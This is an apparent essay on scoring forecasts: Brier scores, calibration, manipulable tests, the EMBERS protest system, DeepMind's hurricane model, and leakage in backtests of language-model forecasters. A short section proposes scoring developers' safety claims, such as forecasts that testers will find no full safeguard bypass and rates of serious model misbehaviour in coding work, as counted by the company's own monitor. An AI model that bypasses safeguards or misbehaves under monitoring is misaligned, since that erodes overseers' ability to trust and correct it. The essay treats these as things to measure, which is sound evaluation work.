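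Finley's record looks different after this treatment. If "tornado" counts as 100 percent and "no tornado" as zero, his Brier score is 0.034, against 0.018 for always stating the base rate, and his skill is about −90 percent. Almost all of the damage is calibration error. Had he said "28 percent" in place of "tornado" and "0.9 percent" in place of "no tornado", the same judgements would have earned a skill of 14 percent. Those corrected numbers use hindsight, so he could not have hit them exactly in 1884, but a rough correction would have done most of the work. (The mathematician M. H. Doolittle reached the same 14 percent by another route in 1885, when he proposed a measure that removed the successes due to chance.)

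Poor calibration can badly worsen even experts' scores. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, quote Tetlock's finding that optimistic pundits gave 65 percent to rosy scenarios that happened 15 percent of the time, while pessimists gave 70 percent to bleak ones that happened 12 percent of the time. The optimists' calibration error alone accounts for 0.25 of their Brier score on those scenarios, which totals about 0.38. Answering "50 percent" every time would have given them a better score of 0.25.

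A skill figure depends heavily on the baseline. Siegert scored 27 years of forecasts of average European summer temperature, using a score related to the Brier score that handles quantities such as degrees. The forecasts had an error of 0.138, against 0.22 for a baseline that used the spread of temperatures over the whole period, which gives a skill of 37 percent. But European summers were getting warmer, and a baseline that also used the previous year's temperature had an error of only 0.18, which cuts the skill to 23 percent. Siegert advises using the best forecast that would be easily available if the one under test did not exist. A developer has an incentive to choose a weaker baseline, because it makes the skill figure higher.

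Calibration is also hard to measure from a short record. If a forecaster never states the same probability twice, each group of forecasts with the same probability contains only one event, whose frequency can only be 0 or 100 percent. The forecaster will then appear to have a large calibration error and perfect resolution, whatever the truth. Analysts therefore pool nearby probabilities, such as those from 60 to 70 percent, but each pool still needs enough events to give a reliable frequency.

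### When only first place counts

A proper score rewards honesty only if the forecaster wants the best expected score. In most contests, forecasters want to win.

Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters competing for a prize that goes to whoever gets the better Brier score. The first believes an event has an 80 percent chance of happening, and the second believes 90 percent. If both report what they believe, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which they consider 20 percent likely. If the first claims 95 percent instead, they win whenever the event happens, which they consider 80 percent likely. Exaggerating therefore quadruples the first forecaster's estimated chance of winning, even though it worsens their expected Brier score.

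Andrew Landgraf reasoned this way when he won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict the results of the US college basketball tournament. He explained afterwards that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The probabilities he submitted may therefore not have been his best estimates for the games, which were presumably what the organisers wanted.

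Changing the scoring rule does not fix this. Witkowski and colleagues prove that in any contest that picks its winner without an element of chance, honest reporting is sometimes not the single best strategy. They propose a lottery in which each of n contestants starts with a 1/n chance of the prize. The organiser then raises or lowers that chance by 1/n times the difference between the contestant's score and the average score of the others, where a perfect score is 1. In the example above, the person who believes 80 percent now expects a 50.5 percent chance of winning by reporting 80 percent and a 49.4 percent chance by reporting 95 percent.

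These numbers also show that a lottery on one event hardly favours the better forecaster. With many independent events, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches certainty as the number of events grows. The method needs a score with a worst possible value, so it cannot use the logarithmic rule.

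An AI developer that can advertise first place on a leaderboard such as ForecastBench, but gains little from coming fourth, also has some reason to submit probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than its model supports. This incentive should weaken as the number of questions grows, because exaggeration slightly worsens the expected score on every question while luck tends to even out. A reviewer can look for signs of exaggeration in the calibration error.

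### How to pass a test without knowing anything

Everything so far compares forecasters with one another or with a baseline. A test that a forecaster could pass or fail alone would be convenient, and calibration seems a natural candidate. If it rains on 70 percent of the days for which someone forecasts a 70 percent chance of rain, that person would seem to know something about rain.

Foster and Vohra give a simple reason to doubt calibration as a measure of accuracy. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always says "50 percent" is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says "90 percent" before each wet day and "10 percent" before each dry day is not, because it always rains after "90 percent" and never after "10 percent". But the second forecaster has a better Brier score, 0.01 compared with 0.25 (lower is better).

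A forecaster can also cheat. Olszewski and Sandroni's *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (2008) starts with a crude test that checks only whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency of rain. A forecaster can pass it by saying "50 percent" on the first day, then "100 percent" whenever the forecasts so far have been too low on average and "0 percent" whenever they have been too high. The sum of the forecasts then stays within half a day of the number of wet days, so after 100 days the average forecast differs from the frequency of rain by half a percentage point. This forecaster passes the test, but if the weather is a series of coin flips, their Brier score is about 0.5, twice as bad as if they had said "50 percent" every day.

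A stricter test would separately check the days when the forecaster said 70 percent, 80 percent and so on. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass this test, whatever the weather does. They circulated the result in 1991, but it took seven years to appear in a journal, partly because several editors rejected it, saying it "cannot be true".

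*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between the forecaster and a rainmaker who wants to make the forecaster look badly calibrated. The rainmaker chooses each day's weather with full knowledge of the past, and may choose at random. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, they could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to the nearest 10 percent and announce the result. On days when the forecast is 70 percent, the true chance is between 65 and 75 percent, so over enough such days it will rain between about 60 and 80 percent of the time. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to any strategy the rainmaker uses.

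The surprising step comes from John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers two-player games with a finite number of possible moves, in which the players may randomise. If a player has, for each of the opponent's strategies, a reply that secures a certain result, then that player also has a single strategy that secures it against all of them. This inference is valid in these games but not in general. As Hart points out, every child has a mother, but no one is the mother of all children. The single strategy that the theorem supplies requires no knowledge of the weather.

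Randomising is essential. A rainmaker who could work out each forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50 percent and keep the day dry otherwise, which would leave the forecaster badly calibrated. Choosing the forecast at random keeps it hidden until the weather is settled. Hart shows that reaching an average calibration error of 1/N takes at most N³ days, which is 1,000 days for an error of 10 percentage points and 8,000 days for 5 points.

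The problem is not limited to calibration tests. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that it affects every test that meets two reasonable conditions. The test must reach a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts, and it must be very likely to pass anyone who states the true probabilities, whatever they are. A forecaster who knows nothing can randomise their forecasts so that they are guaranteed at least the same chance of passing. Olszewski and Sandroni extended this result to tests that can keep collecting data for ever. The proof again treats forecasting as a game against nature. If the forecaster knew nature's strategy, they could announce the true probabilities and would probably pass. A version of the minimax theorem then shows that a single randomised strategy works against every strategy nature could use.

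These theorems rest on assumptions that a reviewer can sometimes break:

- The test must be willing to pass any true theory, however strange. A tester who rules out some theories in advance may escape the result, at the risk of rejecting a forecaster who is right.
- The test must use only the outcomes and the forecasts that were actually made.
- The forecaster must know the test, or at least the odds with which the tester will choose among several. Olszewski and Sandroni show that no single strategy can pass every test of this kind at once, so surprise does help.
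- The forecaster must have unlimited computing power and face the test alone.

A proper score does not solve the problem by itself. Foster and Vohra consider a rule that passes forecasters whose logarithmic score is as good as anyone could achieve. To set that pass mark, the tester would have to know how unpredictable the events are, which corresponds to the p(1 − p) term in the Brier score. But a tester who knew that would already know much of what the forecaster was supposed to supply. They conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but cannot validate one alone.

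The theorems do not prove that track records are worthless, because Murphy's formula limits what the cheat can gain. A forecaster with no calibration error scores at least as well as someone who always states the base rate, but needs resolution to score any better, and the theorems do not guarantee resolution. They do show that "our model is well calibrated" is a weak claim, even when it is true.

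### Comparing rivals and limiting computation

The most practical solution is to add a second forecaster. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that if one of two experts knows the true probabilities, a simple comparison can identify that expert. Foster and Vohra add that the test needs no prior knowledge of the truth and reaches any desired level of confidence in a fixed time. The test may not tell the experts apart if their forecasts are nearly the same, but then it hardly matters which one a client listens to.

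The comparison uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability one forecaster gave to everything that happened divided by the probability the other gave. Suppose one forecaster gives a 70 percent chance of rain every day and the other gives 50 percent. Each wet day multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. If the true chance is 70 percent, the ratio typically passes 100 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster after about eight weeks. The logarithm of this ratio is the difference between the forecasters' total logarithmic scores, so anyone who has both totals for the same questions can calculate the ratio.

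A rival helps because a forecast can count as true even when the forecaster knows little. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a season will have a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of rain each day. Before the season starts, "50 percent" is a correct forecast for someone who hasn't seen the coin, so a test that always passes true forecasts has to accept it. A forecaster tested alone can therefore pass by giving averages like this one. If a rival has seen the coin and forecasts 90 percent, the 50 percent forecast soon looks poor by comparison.

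*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a related test of whether each expert is calibrated given the others' forecasts. For example, it takes the days when one expert gave a 70 percent chance of rain and another gave 30 percent, and measures how often it rained. At most one of them can be right about those days. An expert who knows the true probabilities will pass whatever the others do, and an uninformed expert will fail in all but a set of cases that is small in a technical sense.

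These results assume that at least one forecaster is informed. Foster and Vohra describe work by Olszewski and Sandroni showing that when none is, several ignorant forecasters can each pass a comparative test meant to find the one who knows the truth. Feinberg and Stewart have a modified test that ignorant forecasters can't all pass together, but some informed forecasters fail it. Winning a comparison shows that a forecaster is better than the others, who may themselves be poor.

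The forecasts also have to be sealed. A contestant who knows how the rival makes forecasts, and how the judges will compare them, again faces a known test, and the earlier theorems apply. Hart mentions a more direct danger, a procedure that takes in another forecaster's predictions as they appear and, in the long run, beats that forecaster's Brier score by the size of the forecaster's calibration error. Someone could use it to improve on the newcomer in the rainy town without learning what makes it rain. If an AI model can read a public forecast before giving its own, a slightly better score may show only that it copied that forecast and corrected its calibration.

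Another way to make a test hard to cheat is to rely on the limits of the forecaster's computing power. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2006) describes such a test, which is also quick to run. It treats the sequence of outcomes, a string of ones and zeros, as a possible code for a large number followed by its prime factors. If the string contains the correct factors, the test fails any forecaster who gave them a very low probability after seeing the number. A forecaster who states the true probabilities will rarely fail. A forecaster who doesn't know them could pass whatever string appeared only if they could factor any number, and much modern encryption depends on that being infeasible for large numbers. A second version of the test would require the cheat to solve problems that computer scientists believe are even harder.

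Real events do not encode prime factors, so nobody will audit a forecasting model this way. The result matters because it shows that cheating every possible test would take an infeasible amount of computation. It is less reassuring about calibration tests, which researchers have found can be cheated with simple procedures that need far less computation.

A reviewer can also use existing knowledge. In *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, Stewart (2009) has the tester start with her own beliefs about how events unfold and compare the expert's forecasts with hers. According to those beliefs, the test will usually separate informed experts from uninformed ones. It fails mainly when she would quickly have learned the true probabilities herself, in which case she hardly needs an expert.

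Finally, a reviewer could ask for the forecasting method as well as its forecasts. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that a full theory specifies what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently, and their later paper, *A nonmanipulable test* (2009), uses this idea to construct a test that cannot be gamed. The known tests of this kind are mainly of theoretical interest, and some can take an extremely long time to catch a cheat. Still, the basic idea is easier to apply to AI models than to human pundits, because a reviewer with access to a model can give it an invented history and see what it predicts.

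### Scoring a developer's safety claims

Developers could use the same rules for claims about safety. Suppose a company publishes a forecast before releasing a model, giving an 80 percent probability that outside testers will find no full bypass within 200 hours. A full bypass is a method that reliably gets the model to answer the requests its safeguards should block. The company's Brier score on the claim is 0.04 if the testers find no full bypass in that time and 0.64 if they find one.

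One such result would be almost no evidence of the company's judgement, so the company would need to make many claims over several releases. Suppose it makes ten claims at 80 percent with each release, and eight of the first ten hold up. That is consistent with good calibration, but if each claim really had only a 60 percent chance of holding up, eight or more would still do so about 17 percent of the time. After five releases, the chance of 40 or more out of 50 holding up would be only about 0.2 percent.

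That calculation treats the claims as independent, but they would not be. One weakness in a model could make several claims false, so 50 claims would provide less information than 50 separate days of weather. Reviewers would do better to count releases as well as claims.

They would also need a baseline. If claims of this kind had held up 60 percent of the time across the industry, a forecaster who always said "60 percent" would score 0.20 on a record of 40 successes in 50. The company would score 0.16, for a skill of 20 percent. A better baseline would be sealed probabilities that outside forecasters submit for the same claims. The company knows far more about its model than they do, so if it can't beat them, either its knowledge is not helping or it is not saying what it believes.

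A developer might well not state the probability it believes, because it can win customers by sounding safe, whereas a weather forecaster gains little by exaggerating the chance of rain. A developer that believes a claim is 80 percent likely to be true but states 95 percent worsens its expected Brier score on that claim by only 0.15², or 0.0225. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only for a forecaster who cares about nothing but the score. That would be roughly true of a developer only if something valuable depended on the score, such as an insurance premium or a customer's decision to buy.

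Unlike a weather forecaster, a developer can also influence the outcome. It could hire weak testers, give them a slow connection, or dispute whether a bypass was "full". The statement would therefore have to name the model version, the testers, their access, which requests count, and who decides. Someone else should choose at least some of the claims, because a developer that chooses them all can fill its record with easy predictions.

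Some existing claims are close to this form. OpenAI predicted that GPT-6 Astra would misbehave seriously about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol in its staff's coding work. It could have added, for example, that it was 80 percent sure the true ratio of Astra's rate to Sol's would fall between 0.3 and 0.7. Scoring that forecast would require only the two rates from real use, counted by the same monitor under the same rules and published whether or not they were favorable.

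## Government scoring of forecasts sent in before the event

A government can measure how well a private model forecasts without examining its internals. The model's owner submits each forecast before the event. Someone other than the owner records what happened and matches forecasts to events under rules fixed in advance, and every forecast counts toward the score, including the inaccurate ones.

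This procedure supplies three things that outsiders lacked for the CIA's Policon test: the dates, the matching rules and the complete list of forecasts. The developer can keep its code and data secret, because the score depends only on the forecasts and the events.

### Protest warnings in Latin America

EMBERS is an automated system that predicts protests, strikes and other civil unrest in ten Latin American countries, using tweets, news reports, exchange rates and other public data. A team led by Virginia Tech built it for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system began sending forecasts in November 2012 and had sent more than 12,000 by early 2014, without anyone checking them first.

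Each warning gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason, whether the protest would be violent, and a probability. EMBERS emailed it to IARPA and to MITRE, an independent organisation that ran the evaluation, and the date of the email became the forecast date. MITRE's analysts read newspapers to compile a monthly list of the protests that had happened, and MITRE scored the warnings against it. The EMBERS team had no part in compiling the list, but it wrote the papers that report the scores, so it chose which results to publish.

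A warning could match a protest only if EMBERS had sent it before the newspaper report, both were in the same country, and the predicted and actual dates were no more than seven days apart. A stricter version also required the two places to be within 300 kilometres of each other. A program then paired warnings with protests, one to one, in whatever way gave the highest total quality. The main measures were:

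- **Lead time:** the number of days between the warning and the newspaper report.
- **Precision:** the share of warnings that matched a protest.
- **Recall:** the share of protests that matched a warning.
- **Quality:** how closely a matched warning described the protest, from 0 to 4.

Lead time runs until the newspaper report, not the protest, so EMBERS could in principle earn credit for "predicting" a protest that took place the day before the forecast. This probably makes little difference to the average lead time of almost nine days, since newspapers rarely take that long to report a protest.

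The quality score gives up to one point each for the date, place, type of protest and group. The date loses a seventh of a point for each day of error. The place earns a third of a point for the right country, another third for the right state and the last third for the right city. The type earns a third each for predicting unrest at all, for the reason, and for whether it was violent. The group earns a full point or nothing. Suppose a warning is two days out, names the right state but the wrong city, gets the reason right but not the violence, and names the right group. It scores 0.71 + 0.67 + 0.67 + 1, or 3.05, close to EMBERS's average. A matched warning cannot score below 0.67, because the matching rules already require the right country and every warning predicts unrest.

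Ramakrishnan and colleagues published these results by country, apparently for a single recent month. The last column, calculated from their figures, is recall divided by precision. Because warnings and protests are matched one to one, this gives roughly the number of warnings sent for each protest.

| Country | Quality | Recall | Precision | Lead time (days) | Warnings per protest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
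| Argentina | 3.20 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 10.4 | 1.8 |
| Brazil | 3.39 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 11.8 | 2.2 |
| Chile | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Colombia | 2.86 | 0.59 | 0.94 | 7.9 | 0.6 |
| Ecuador | 2.59 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| El Salvador | 2.85 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 10.6 | 1.4 |
| Mexico | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 8.3 | 1.4 |
| Paraguay | 3.27 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 8.6 | 0.7 |
| Uruguay | 3.05 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 8.8 | 2.2 |
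| Venezuela | 3.01 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| All | 3.11 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 8.9 | 1.2 |

EMBERS's warnings matched every recorded protest in six countries, but it sent more warnings than there were protests in each of them. In Colombia and Paraguay it sent fewer warnings than there were protests. Nearly all of those warnings matched a protest, but EMBERS missed more than a third of the protests there. Much of the difference between countries may therefore come from how readily EMBERS issued warnings.

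EMBERS's probabilities were less impressive, scoring 0.76 overall on MITRE's measure, which was 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better. Since 69 percent of its warnings matched a protest, attaching "69 percent" to every warning would have scored 0.79. EMBERS also scored lower in the same comparison for each of the ten countries. The comparison is slightly unfair because nobody knew those percentages in advance. Warnings with higher probabilities did match more often, so the probabilities contained some information, but poor calibration seems to have offset its effect on the score.

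### How the matching rules changed the score

A quality score of 3.11 means little without a comparison, so the team built a base-rate model that issued warnings at the same rate as protests had occurred over the previous three months. Under the lenient rules, EMBERS scored about 0.4 points higher on quality than this model. When a match also required the predicted and actual places to be within 300 kilometres of each other, its lead grew to about 1.0 points.

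The likely reason is that Brazil has so many protests that a warning for almost any city will match one somewhere in the country. A model can do well under the looser rule by using only how often Brazilians protest. The stricter rule rewards predicting where they will protest, which is presumably what an analyst wants to know. Anyone who chose between the two rules after seeing the results could have made EMBERS look much better or much worse.

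The team also tried matching warnings to protests in chronological order, so that an earlier warning could not be paired with a later protest while a later warning was paired with an earlier one. This reduced the number of matches and the overall quality, but EMBERS still beat the base-rate model.

Only matched warnings have a quality score, so a system can raise its average by withholding doubtful warnings. A sponsor who looked only at quality would reward it for doing so. EMBERS had a component that withheld such warnings, and the team could use it to raise the most common quality score from about 2.25 to about 3.2, though this lowered recall. The component was useful because some analysts want a few good warnings and others want to miss nothing.

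IARPA avoided this problem by setting targets for five measures at once. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) compares those targets with the results after 12, 24 and 36 months. EMBERS beat the lead-time target at all three points, with 9.8 days at month 36 against a target of 7. It missed the quality target at all three, though the gap narrowed from 0.43 points to 0.1. At month 36 it also just missed the recall target, with 0.79 against 0.80. Without those targets, the team could have advertised the lead time and said little about the other measures.

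Scoring against an outside record also exposed failures. In 2014 the team presented its forecasting of Brazil's huge protests of June 2013 as a success, but Muthiah and colleagues later acknowledged that EMBERS had missed the beginning of the protests, although it caught the later surge. EMBERS also missed the sudden growth of Brazil's protests in March 2015, partly because the team had just replaced the software that reads dates in text. The new software had no Portuguese rules, so the team had translated the Spanish ones, and the translations worked badly. A test on old data might never have caught this mistake, because it came from how the team ran the system that month, not from the forecasting method.

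### Google DeepMind's hurricane model in 2025

Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and strength for up to five days ahead. After the season, it scores these forecasts, and those from the computer models its forecasters use, against the "best track", its reconstruction of what each storm did. In 2025 it used AI models in live forecasting for the first time. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scored Google DeepMind's model alongside the Center's own forecasts.

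Track error is the distance between the storm's predicted and actual centres, in nautical miles (one is 1.85 kilometres). Intensity error is the difference between the predicted and actual maximum wind speeds, in knots. If the Center issues a special update between regular forecasts, the original forecast still counts, so the Center cannot replace a bad forecast with a better one.

The baseline for track is a simple model called CLIPER5, which uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but has no information about the current atmosphere. A similar model, Decay-SHIFOR5, provides the baseline for intensity. Two days ahead in the Atlantic, CLIPER5 had an average track error of 191.0 nautical miles and DeepMind's model had 41.4. DeepMind's skill, or its percentage improvement on the baseline, was therefore

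100 × (191.0 − 41.4) ÷ 191.0 = 78 percent.

The official forecast had an error of 49.2 and a skill of 74 percent. The table gives errors at three lead times, with skill in brackets.

| Measure | Hours ahead | Forecasts | Baseline | Official forecast | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track | 12 | 193 | 41.0 | 20.4 (50%) | 19.6 (52%) |
| | 48 | 135 | 191.0 | 49.2 (74%) | 41.4 (78%) |
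| | 120 | 59 | 428.8 | 168.5 (61%) | 173.1 (60%) |
| Atlantic intensity | 12 | 195 | 8.4 | 6.1 (27%) | 7.1 (15%) |
| | 48 | 137 | 22.9 | 13.1 (43%) | 12.3 (46%) |
| | 120 | 59 | 37.3 | 20.4 (45%) | 21.9 (41%) |
| Eastern Pacific track | 12 | 180 | 32.4 | 18.0 (44%) | 18.3 (44%) |
| | 48 | 116 | 149.0 | 41.1 (72%) | 38.7 (74%) |
| | 120 | 49 | 403.7 | 111.9 (72%) | 87.3 (78%) |
| Eastern Pacific intensity | 12 | 180 | 7.3 | 5.4 (26%) | 6.3 (14%) |
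| | 48 | 116 | 16.8 | 10.3 (39%) | 11.5 (32%) |
| | 120 | 49 | 24.3 | 14.2 (42%) | 16.7 (31%) |

DeepMind's model was very good at predicting where storms would go. In the Atlantic it beat the official track forecast at every lead time up to four days, and in the eastern Pacific at every lead time from 36 hours onward. It was less good at predicting their strength, doing worse than the official forecast at all eight lead times in the eastern Pacific and clearly worse in the Atlantic at 12 hours and at five days.

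The baseline matters a great deal when judging a single season. In 2025, the official five-day intensity forecasts for the Atlantic had an average error of 20.4 knots, 50 percent more than in the previous five years. But storms that year were unusually hard to predict, and the baseline's error rose by 90 percent. The forecasts' skill, which is the percentage by which their error was smaller than the baseline's, therefore rose from 32 to 46 percent.

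Outsiders can also use these figures to check other people's claims. When Google DeepMind (2026) announced a *Nature* paper on the model in August, it said that the model's three-day forecasts were as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In the Atlantic in 2025, the model's three-day track error was 66.5 nautical miles. The main European physics-based model had an error of 65.2 at two days, so the claim holds almost exactly against that model. The Center's best blend of models had an error of 66.3 at two and a half days, so the gain over that blend was about 12 hours. The gain over the official forecast was about nine hours.

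The Center's own claims about its forecasts need checking too. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett described the official forecast as the most skilful, "surpassing any individual model forecast". This matches the Atlantic track results for 2023 to 2025 among models that ran in all three years, but not DeepMind's results for 2025.

### Comparing models on identical cases

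The Center compares models only on forecasts that all of them made. Without this rule, a model that was switched off during the hardest storms would have an advantage. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms of 2025 or the first five in the eastern Pacific, so the comparison leaves out those storms for every model.

The official two-day track error averaged 53.4 nautical miles across all 148 forecasts in the Atlantic season. On the 135 shared forecasts, it averaged 49.2, while DeepMind's model averaged 41.4. Comparing DeepMind's figure with the full-season official error would have exaggerated its lead by about half. The official error on the other 13 forecasts averaged about 97 nautical miles, so those cases were much harder. The shared forecasts don't show how DeepMind's model would have done on those 13.

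The rule can therefore hide how often a model misses a storm. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper by Google's scientists, follows the Center's procedure for some comparisons, scoring only cases in which every model predicted an active storm. For other tests, such as those of wind-speed probabilities, it counts all of each model's forecasts. In the published *Peer Review File* (2026), an anonymous referee objected that scoring only shared cases favours "cautious" systems, which miss many storms but forecast the remaining few very well, and asked for each system's hit rate as well. The Center limits the problem by leaving out any model that was available for less than two-thirds of the Center's forecasts, but a model could still skip a difficult third. Reporting how many forecasts each model missed, and the error of the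 official forecasts in those cases, would help readers judge how much this matters.

### How far to trust the hurricane result

Hogsett said that the Center had "partnered directly with Google DeepMind" to develop the model. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez, the verification report's first two authors, also co-wrote the *Nature* paper. The Center also compiles the best track itself, which takes some judgement, because its analysts smooth out short-term wobbles in a storm's path.

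This is less separation than MITRE had from the EMBERS team. But the Center was also scoring a model that competed with its own forecasters, and it reported that the model often did better. Google had been publishing the model's live forecasts since 12 June 2025, so other people could check them. The referee who asked for hit rates had already checked them, and found that the model's probability forecasts of intensity were better than those of existing models.

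The Center's forecasters could also look at DeepMind's output before issuing the official forecast. This makes the model's wins on track more striking, but it also means that some of the official forecast's accuracy may come from the model. CIRA's *New Publication* (2026), from the Center's research partner at Colorado State University, describes work to add DeepMind's model to the blends of models that forecasters consult, so the official forecast and the model will become harder to separate.

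On 25 September, during the season, Google also upgraded the software that turns the neural network's output into a storm's path and strength. Alet and colleagues found that this noticeably improved the intensity forecasts. The 2025 score therefore covers two versions. Google re-scored the whole season with the newer version, which is useful, but only the forecasts it sent at the time were made before the outcomes were known.

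The most serious limit is the small number of storms. The 59 five-day Atlantic forecasts come from at most 11 named storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong together, so a single storm can move the average. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) gives an official five-day track error of around 100 nautical miles for Hurricane Melissa, against 162 for the whole season. DeepMind's deficit of 4.6 nautical miles at five days in the Atlantic is therefore no evidence that it was worse. Its lead of about 25 nautical miles in the eastern Pacific is more impressive, though it also comes from one season.

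Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) gives unofficial figures for a second season, through 6 September, from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. In the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30 percent better than the official ones at five days, and the two were about equal on intensity. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by mid-October DeepMind was still ahead on track in Franklin's preliminary figures.

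Franklin is also a co-author of the *Nature* paper, and the Center has not yet published its full verification of 2026. The new evidence is mostly about the Pacific. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) reports 10 named storms in the Atlantic, only one of which became a hurricane. Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) quotes NOAA figures of 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes in the eastern Pacific.

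Scoring forecasts only by their average distance error also gives no credit for steadiness, which forecasters value. People deciding whether to evacuate need a forecast that does not change direction every six hours, and the Center gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. For Hurricane Lowell, which brushed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors, but its forecasts shifted far more than the official ones. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner.

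### Why this is harder for AI safety

Weather suits this kind of test unusually well. The Center issued 538 forecasts for the Atlantic and eastern Pacific in 2025, most with several lead times to score, and knew the outcome of each within five days. Forecasters can measure errors in nautical miles, a unit they all define the same way. Outsiders can see every hurricane by satellite, and predicting a storm's path does not change it.

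Protests are harder to score. Hundreds happen every month across the ten countries, but analysts have to decide what counts as one and can list only those that newspapers report. A good warning can also lead to its own forecast being wrong, because, as Muthiah and colleagues point out, protesters may call off the event if the government responds to their grievances in time.

Almost none of these conditions hold for claims that an AI model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Catastrophes are too rare to score the claims against, there is no agreed unit for measuring danger, and the outcome may take years to appear. A developer that predicts a failure and takes the warning seriously will also try to prevent it, which makes the forecast hard to score.

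Forecasts of everyday failures are more promising to score. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-6 Astra would seriously misbehave in coding work, which its staff do with the model in large volumes, so results should be available within weeks. But newspapers don't report what a coding agent did inside OpenAI, so the company holds the only logs, and it uses its own monitor to classify misbehavior as serious. A government could take on MITRE's role by collecting the predicted rates before release and having its own analysts classify a random sample of the logs afterwards.

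## Testing claims that language models can forecast

Questions about elections or wars often take months or years to resolve, whereas the National Hurricane Center can score its longest forecasts within five days. By the time such questions resolve, the developer may have replaced the model that answered them. Researchers therefore often test language models on questions that events have already settled. In these tests, called backtests, they choose a past date, try to limit the model to what people knew then, and ask it what would happen next. A backtest gives a score almost at once, which is very useful for comparing several versions of a system.

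The danger is leakage, where information about the answers reaches the model before or during the test. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this happens.

### How answers leak into tests on past events

Developers publish a cutoff date for each model's training data, and a backtest normally uses events after that date. The date warns users that the model may lack recent news, but it does not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose stated cutoff was October 2023. They asked it when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year, and it did not identify a meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. Even so, the researchers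 recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using only events after the model's release.

A forecasting model also needs recent news, so most systems let it search the web with a setting that hides pages published after the test date. The setting is unreliable, partly because websites update pages without changing the date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, a Japanese group of atomic-bomb survivors, and limited the results to pages dated January through September 2024. One result, dated 14 January, mentioned the group's Nobel Peace Prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October.

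Even correctly dated pages can leak information about later events through their ranking, because search engines rank old pages with today's software. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works. Few people would have connected that date with that subject before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Filtering out pages that mention later events does not fix the ranking. It may even make the model look more accurate than it is, by removing pages whose original version would have led it to the wrong answer.

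The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher puts the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the researcher already has an answer in 2025, it must be no. Similarly, if a set contains only questions resolved by January 2024, and one of them is whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036, the answer must be yes. Paleka and colleagues found that the answers to at least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published set, and at least 10 percent in another, could be deduced this way.

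Some researchers instead have a language model write the questions from old news stories. News mostly covers things that happened, so the answers lean towards yes, and nobody would have thought to ask many of the questions beforehand. One was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions from the same set as that one, without giving it any news. On questions with four possible answers, it was right up to 80 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

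A model can match human forecasters by copying them. Many test questions come from sites where people post their forecasts, sometimes for years before the event, and those forecasts may be in the model's training data or search results.

Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any of this raised a particular published score. But developers who rely on a backtest have to show that none of it raised their own score, which is hard, especially when the claimed lead is small.

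### The 2024 claim of superhuman forecasting

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, announced FiveThirtyNine, a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it beat experienced human forecasters and did about as well as crowds of them. They reasoned that the bot was superhuman because crowds are mostly better than any one person. The announcement on the forum LessWrong, *AI forecasting bots incoming*, kept this argument but introduced the system as just "an AI forecasting bot".

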